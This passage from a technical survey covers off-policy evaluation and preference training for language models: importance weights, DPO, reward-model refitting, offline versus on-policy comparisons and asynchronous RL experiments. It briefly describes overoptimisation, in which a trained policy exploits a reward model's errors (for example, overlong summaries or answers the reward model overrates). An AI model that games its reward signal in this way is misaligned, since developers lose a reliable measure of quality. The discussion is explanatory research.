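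The weighted estimators again lacked exact weights. Logging was deterministic because the agents always chose their most probable output, so the researchers used the model's token probabilities in place of propensities. The direct method in this test also differed from the one that did so well on the GPT-5 benchmark. It predicted rewards from the logged pages without considering what the new agent would do, so it gave every version the same value within each single-agent test.

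### Short answers and choices from a list

Importance weighting should work better when the output is short or the system chooses from a fixed list. Landesberg and Narayan expect it to remain useful for short outputs, near-copies of the old system and choices between tools, but they tested neither short outputs nor tool choice. In the closest retrospective test, by Bhargava and colleagues, both policies chose among the same seven answers, and set-based weights did well for lists of three or more.

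Tool choice is a promising case because the weights can stay small. Suppose the old version of an assistant chooses among five tools with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the new version with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. No weight exceeds 2, and the effective sample size is 79% of the number of logged examples. These figures hold only if the same model writes the rest of the answer in both versions, so that its probabilities cancel. If the new version also writes differently, the weights must include every token, and the problem of long texts returns.

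For larger sets of outputs, Aouali warns that limiting the importance weights is often not enough and describes a method that weights groups of outputs instead. If 20% of the old system's answers and 40% of the new one's are refusals, every logged refusal gets a weight of 2. The variance then depends on the number of groups rather than the number of possible texts. The estimate is biased if the new system's refusals are better or worse than the old one's, because the log only contains judgements of the old ones. Smaller groups reduce this bias but make the weights more uneven.

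## Training experiments: learning from preferences collected on another model's outputs

Preference training usually begins with pairs of answers from a starting model. It becomes off-policy with the first update, because the model then differs from the one whose answers raters judged. With many public datasets the mismatch is larger, because other models wrote the answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) measured this mismatch on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The starting models gave their own answers a higher probability than the dataset's answers in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

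### How the old model enters the objective

DPO trains a model directly on the logged pairs. It starts from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, whose best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential of the reward: $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Here $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between scores. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and minimises

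$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_i^{-}$ is the other one, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

Every term in the loss is computed on a logged answer, so the loss does not depend directly on the quality of what the new model writes. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer in a pair a probability of 2%. If training lowers the preferred answer to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the loss falls, although the preferred answer has become half as likely. The 2.9 percentage points that the two answers lost go to answers that nobody judged, which may be worse than both.

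RLHF with a reward model avoids part of this problem, because the model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. The usual algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a relative of REINFORCE that limits the size of each update. The new answers are on-policy, but the reward model was fitted to human judgements of the starting model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more of those judgements may not help. Fitting a reward model minimises its average error on the starting model's answers. If no setting of its parameters matches people's preferences everywhere, the best setting for those answers will generally differ from the best one for a later model's answers.

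For example, suppose people prefer longer summaries up to about 60 words, and shorter ones beyond that. If the starting model writes summaries of 20 to 50 words, a simple reward model can fit the log perfectly by scoring longer summaries higher. A policy trained on that reward model may then learn to write 200-word summaries. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls.

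### Offline and on-policy training compared

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and on-policy training using the same preferences. The team at Google DeepMind took four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, and relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. In the offline runs, they trained a smaller model directly on these pairs, using a loss closely related to DPO. In the on-policy runs, they first fitted a preference model to the same pairs. The policy then generated new pairs, the preference model labelled them, and the policy trained on them with the same loss.

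On-policy training produced higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and a higher peak on all four datasets. The advantage was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The researchers tried several settings for the offline runs and only one for the on-policy runs, so the comparison probably favoured offline training. The on-policy runs used no extra labels from the large model, so their better results came from the same log. In both, performance eventually fell as the policy moved further from the starting model.

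The same study tested five explanations for the gap:

| Proposed cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The log covers too few kinds of answer | Train offline on all the pairs from an on-policy run, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena, where most of the gap closed |
| The logged answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final on-policy model | Only slightly better than the starting model |
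| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare accuracy on logged pairs with the quality of the model's own answers | Little correlation, and the on-policy models were near chance on pairs but wrote better answers |
| The loss contrasts two answers | Use a loss closer to ordinary imitation | The gap remained |
| The models are too small | Train larger policies | The gap remained |

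The first test is the most informative. Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order repeats the on-policy run step by step, so the difference came from the order of the data. Light shuffling did not hurt the results, but heavy shuffling did. Training evidently works best when each batch resembles what the model writes at that point. On most of the datasets, the total coverage of the log is therefore not enough to explain the difference, though coverage of the current model's answers may still matter.

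The better answers in the quality test were also further from what the starting model would write, so the test changed both quality and distance from that model. Offline training improved when its data came from a policy close to the starting model. High quality is therefore not enough, although the test does not show that quality is irrelevant. Offline training also made the preferred answers in the log less likely over time, as in the DPO example. The models had only 770 million parameters in most of these runs, and no person judged their answers.

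*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three studies in which on-policy learning often did better, but argues that offline methods are still worth developing. On-policy data also did better in the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, where DPO on newly labelled answers from the latest model beat DPO on a fixed set and kept improving from round to round.

Their theory attributes the advantage to coverage improving with each batch. The full bound for repeated collection also has a term that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but that term is not multiplied by coverage. If coverage is 1,000 and the allowed parameter error $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then, ignoring constants, a fixed log needs about 100,000 comparisons and repeated collection needs about 2,300. At an error of 0.01, a fixed log needs about 10 million and repeated collection about 10,000. The result assumes that each batch is large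 enough and that the labels reflect the preferences the developer cares about. If another model supplies the labels, training converges to that model's preferences.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a case where the imperfect labeller mattered more than the age of the data. The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B, a European language model, on preferences based on a separate reward model's scores. On Danish tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while on-policy DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level. The researchers attribute this to on-policy training repeatedly finding answers the reward model overrated, whereas offline training used its scores only once, to build the dataset. The result covers one model on one set of tasks, and the gain was small, but it shows that fresh answers are useful only if the labels remain reliable as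 the answers change.

According to a 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, offline preference training mostly changes how often a model uses behaviour it already has and may miss failures that appear only in the model's own answers.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

Ackermann and colleagues propose to keep the old judgements and change how much each one counts. When the policy has moved from $\mu$, the starting model, to $\pi$, they refit the reward model with each logged pair weighted by

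$$w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)\,\pi(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)\,\mu(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}$$

This is the importance weight for a pair. The rater's probability of preferring one answer to the other does not depend on which model wrote them, so it cancels in the ratio. With exact weights, the refitted reward model approaches the best available one for the current policy as the log grows. But the error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, and a pair contains twice as many tokens as a single answer.

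Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so the researchers train the policy on 100,000 generated answers between refits. At each refit, they also reset the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy, where the new reward model should be most accurate.

The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot instructions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, instead of human raters, labelled the 278,496 pairs and judged the results. It always chose the answer it scored higher, so the labels lacked the inconsistency of human raters. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference answers for two small language models, Pythia and Qwen.

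| Training method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, summaries | Qwen 1.5B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 31.6% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 67.6% |
| PPO, fixed reward model | 62.9% | 80.5% | 66.1% |
| PPO, reward model refitted once | 71.4% | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| PPO, reward model refitted twice | 73.6% | 89.6% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and modest for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as the labeller and judge, two refits raised Pythia's win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Total training time rose by 19%.

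It is less clear how much of this gain comes from importance weighting. In a single run with Pythia, ordinary PPO reached a win rate of 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The weights were nearly equal, because the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001 to limit the variance. That turns a weight of one million into 1.014 and a weight of $10^{-40}$ into 0.91. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend. The ablations do not include refitting the reward model with all weights equal to 1, which would separate the effect of the weights from that of a new fit.

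Weighted preference optimisation, an earlier method, similarly modifies DPO by multiplying each pair's loss by the current policy's probability of the two answers, but it doesn't divide by the old model's probability. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this adjustment is correct only if the old model chose uniformly among all answers. In their tests, weighted preference optimisation beat plain DPO in three of six comparisons and lost in the other three.

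*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) addresses the same drift differently, by giving the reward model the policy's internal activations as an extra input so that the scores can adjust as the policy changes. The paper reports significant improvements with little extra computation.

### Doubly robust preference optimisation

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the doubly robust estimator to pairs. Their measure of a policy's value is the probability that one of its answers beats an answer from the model that produced the log. They need two ingredients. The first is a preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$, which predicts how likely people are to prefer $y$ to $y'$. The second is an estimate $\hat\mu$ of the logging policy's probabilities, which they call the reference policy. If $z_i$ is 1 when the rater preferred the first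 answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\hat g(x_i,y,y_{i,a}) + (w_{i,1}-w_{i,2})\big(z_i-\hat g(x_i,y_{i,1},y_{i,2})\big)\Big]$$

where $w_{i,a} = \pi(y_{i,a}\mid x_i)/\hat\mu(y_{i,a}\mid x_i)$. The first part has the preference model compare new answers with logged ones. The second corrects it with the human judgement. Suppose the model gives the first logged answer a 70% chance of winning and the rater does prefer it. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the first answer and half as likely to write the second, the correction is $\frac{1}{2}(2-0.5)(1-0.7)$, or 0.225. If the two weights are equal, the pair contributes no correction.

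The doubly robust estimate converges to the true value if either the preference model or the reference policy is right, but it can fail if both are wrong. PPO needs the reward model to be right, and DPO needs the reference policy to be right. Xu and colleagues derive bounds under the Bradley–Terry model in which the doubly robust method's error depends on the product of the reward-model and reference-policy errors, while PPO and DPO each have a term for just one of them. If the reference-policy error is 0.1 and the reward-model error is 0.2, these terms are, ignoring constants, 0.02 for the doubly robust method, 0.1 for DPO and 0.2 for PPO.

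A reference-policy error of 0.1 is optimistic for long answers, because small errors in token probabilities multiply across the answer. This matters most for logs that pool answers from several unknown models, where the developer has to estimate the reference policy by training a model to imitate the log. The theory also requires bounded importance weights. In practice the researchers clip them, which introduces bias even when the reference policy is right.

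A simulation with film reviews confirmed the double protection. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, and the target policy's true win probability was 0.681. The researchers made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using the language model from before it had learned to write reviews. With both wrong, the error in the estimated win probability hardly fell beyond 800 pairs. With either one right, the error was much smaller, and with both right it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs.

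The training experiments used human preferences on Reddit summaries and chatbot answers, and GPT-4o judged the results. On summaries, the method won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. On chatbot answers, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model did about as well as DPO and won 57% of comparisons with PPO, which used the same reward model. The version with a more flexible preference model did better. The comparison with PPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the correction, although the two methods also maximise different objectives.

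### Importance weights in large training runs

In 2026, most large-scale experiments with importance weights concerned asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which some processors generate answers while others update the model. Each answer comes from a version of the model that is several updates old, a delay known as the lag. The rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Because these experiments involve no human feedback, they show only how the weights behave.

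In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics at a lag of up to ten updates, weighting each answer by the full sequence ratio, capped at 8. The effective sample size fell first, as a few answers came to dominate each update, and then the policy moved abruptly and accuracy collapsed. To prevent this, they made the size of each update proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so a fall from 80% of the batch to 20% halves the step. They also chose the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. With both changes, the model reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 72.0% for training without lag, and used 93 GPU hours instead of 134. Training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates.

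Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, replace the cap with a smooth function of the sequence ratio $W$:

$$\phi(W) = W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$$

With $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 3$, the values used for better-than-average answers, an answer with a ratio of 1 keeps a weight of 1, while one with a ratio of 10 gets almost no weight. A cap would leave the second answer with the greatest weight in the batch. The researchers split each set of generated answers into eight successive updates, so the data were more out of date by the later updates. On a 30-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 57.0% with clipped token ratios, 59.1% with length-normalised ratios and 70.0% with the smooth weights. On two smaller models, the smooth weights beat the same two methods by 1.5 to 6.3 points.

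Token ratios can also work. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave them unclipped but discard an entire answer if the probabilities of its tokens have changed too much on average. Training stayed stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four. When they discarded individual tokens instead, training collapsed near update 1,200. Discarding a token leaves the later tokens in a context that the old model wrote. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) found token ratios more accurate than sequence ratios or no weights at a lag of 16. All three versions in that test also gave each token credit for its effect on later drift.

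These experiments do not agree on the best ratio. The successful methods all limit either the influence of extreme weights or the drift of whole answers, and simple capping was not always enough. The experiments are also easier than training on a log of human preferences, because the system records the propensities and the old model is at most a few hundred updates behind. A company that trains this year's model on last year's ratings has a much larger gap to correct.

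### Corrected logs and fresh preferences

The evidence that correction saves human judgements is indirect. Ackermann and colleagues got better summaries from the same labels, but did not measure how many extra labels ordinary PPO would need to match them. When they reduced the number of labelled pairs, their method still beat PPO, but DPO beat both on the smallest datasets. Xu and colleagues also compared methods on fixed datasets. The asynchronous experiments saved computing time rather than labels. So far, the main demonstrated benefit of correction is that a policy can train for longer before its rewards or updates become unreliable.

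Fresh preferences can also cover kinds of answer that the log lacks, such as the 200-word summaries in the example above. The largest measured saving was Asghari and colleagues' tenfold reduction in labels. Their system collected its labels during training, although that was not the only difference. None of these studies compares a corrected log with fresh human preferences at equal cost.

An intermediate option is to fit a reward model to the old log and use it to label the current model's answers, as Tang and colleagues did in their on-policy runs. This requires no new human judgements except a small sample to check that the reward model is still accurate.

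Collecting new preferences may also take less time than repeated rounds suggest. Kim and colleagues prove that two rounds can be enough if half of the comparisons come from the current model and half from a set designed in advance to cover every direction in the feature space. The number of comparisons needed then no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the best answers. Lambert gives a delivery time of about six weeks per contract, so two rounds would take about three months. The proof assumes a simple model with fixed features, and the design requires a separate calculation for every prompt, so the method is not yet practical for large language models.
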